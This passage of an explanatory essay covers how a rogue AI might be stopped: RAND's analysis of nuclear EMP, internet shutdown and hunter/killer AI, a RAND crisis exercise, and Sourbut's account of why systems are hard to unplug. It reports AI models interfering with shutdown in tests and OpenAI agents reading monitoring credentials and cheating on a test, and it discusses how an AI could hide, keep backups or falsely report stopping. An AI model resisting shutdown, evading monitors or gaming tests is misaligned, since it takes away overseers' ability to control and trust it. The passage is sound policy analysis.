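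The chips that large models need are probably the defenders' biggest advantage against them for now, because a home computer can hide a worm but cannot run Kimi K3. This advantage depends on cloud companies checking for unexplained use and being able to report it to someone with the authority to act.

### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. The paper covers only measures that the country could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. Vermeer evaluates three such measures and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

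The first is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At the strongest expected field, a piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up:

*50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts*

That is enough to ruin many small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse could therefore leave the machines that run the AI working while damaging less protected equipment elsewhere. It might still stop the AI by bringing down the power grid, but that would do enormous harm to everyone who depends on electricity.

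A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need:

*15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² ≈ 150 explosions*

A government using nuclear explosions to stop AI copies would have to space out the explosions, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back. An AI with protected backups might also recover sooner than the people trying to stop it.

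The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

| Target | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach | Many are outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once |
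| The address system | The 12 operators of the root servers, at the top of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, shut them down | Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses |
| Cables and exchange points | Crews disconnect the places where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, plus private links and satellites |

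The address system is the easiest target for the US government, since nine of its 12 operators are headquartered there, but a capable AI could do without it. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

An internet shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial machinery. It would not remove the AI from any computer, and a copy with its own weights and power could keep working offline. People would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Administrators had this problem on a small scale in 1988, when they turned off their mail to block the Morris worm and missed the instructions for removing it.

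The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both types would have to break into computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI.

Vermeer considers these tools highly speculative but somewhat more likely to work than the other two options. A hunter under tight human control might be too restricted to win, and one with more freedom might become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin would be a worm that a government released on purpose, and a built-in limit on its copying might fail, as the Morris worm's did. A kill switch could help with cleaning up the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

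Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. These may be more useful than any of the three against an AI that needs thousands of scarce chips. They would do much less damage, and officials could arrange them with other countries before an emergency. Vermeer also recommends planning ahead in this way, and concludes that preventing the crisis matters most.

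### What officials lacked in a simulated crisis

RAND also tested how people might make decisions in such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which about 50 participants in total played the president's senior security advisers. Roughly a third of the participants were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

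The exercise began with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water, power and driverless vehicles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

At first, the participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack. They favoured preparing for a wider conflict if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. The Hugging Face attack posed a similar problem, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 11 days after they began.

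The participants also had no good way to shut down only the dangerous machines. They had no list of vulnerable equipment to disconnect first, no established way to coordinate with the companies that ran it, and little idea of what harm a shutdown would do. Some suggested building physical switches into robots and vehicles, in case the attackers controlled the software.

They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and noted that most such experts work for private companies.

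Some measures made sense no matter who was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of essential services. Governments could prepare these measures now. The exercises are weaker evidence on whether they would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and the participants only discussed their choices.

### Why a system can be hard to unplug without resisting

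Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that can make a system hard to switch off even when it does not resist. The documented shutdowns provide better evidence for some of these properties than for others.

The evidence is strongest for harm that people notice late. Sourbut distinguishes between overlooking a system's power and overlooking the harm it might do. OpenAI's staff overlooked the possible harm on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

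A program can also spread too fast for people to react, as Slammer did. The essay treats faster shutdown mechanisms as only a minor remedy and recommends building systems cautiously instead. The trading cases are more encouraging. CME's automatic five-second pause halted a collapse in prices, but it worked only because a computer could measure the problem directly.

Sourbut expected people's dependence on AI to be one of the first obstacles to unplugging it, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. The protests that led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o fit this prediction.

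Redundancy is less of an obstacle to shutdown than the essay suggests when one operator controls all the machines. Facebook had many data centres, and a single mistaken command disconnected them. Redundancy is a greater obstacle in a peer-to-peer botnet such as Mozi, which can keep running after some of its devices disappear.

Sourbut argues that people often have to wait for a multiplying system to run out of resources, or learn to live with it. The Slammer worm ran out of targets, and Conficker survived for years. But WannaCry and Shai-Hulud slowed much sooner because defenders could control a chokepoint.

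There is less evidence about defences, which in the essay include weapons, hacking, persuasion and legal protection. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's monitoring tool, but staff could still end their runs. Botnet operators have defended their networks more actively, with backup addresses and new versions of their malware.

### When the system resists

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. As *Can't we just unplug it?* points out, a system will often do better at an unfinished task if nobody switches it off. This gives it an incentive to prevent a shutdown, even if it has no fear of death.

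Stop times from trading firms and cloud companies are less useful as a guide to AI because none of that software tried to hide or escape. An AI that resisted shutdown could do either, or falsely report that it had stopped. Operators would then need to check from outside whether it was still running, for example by measuring a machine's power use or network traffic.

A successful drill is also weaker evidence if the program cooperates. Such a drill can show that the command reaches every machine and that staff know how to send it, but not what a model would do if it learned that a shutdown was coming. Developers would have to test that separately, in a sealed environment.

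Conficker is one of the closest historical examples of resistance, because its operators responded when defenders blocked the worm's domain names. They took weeks to write and distribute a new version, and investigators found it almost four weeks before its new list of domain names took effect. Defenders might have much less warning with an AI that could change its own methods. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the company repaired its systems, and they were trying to cheat on a test rather than avoid a shutdown.
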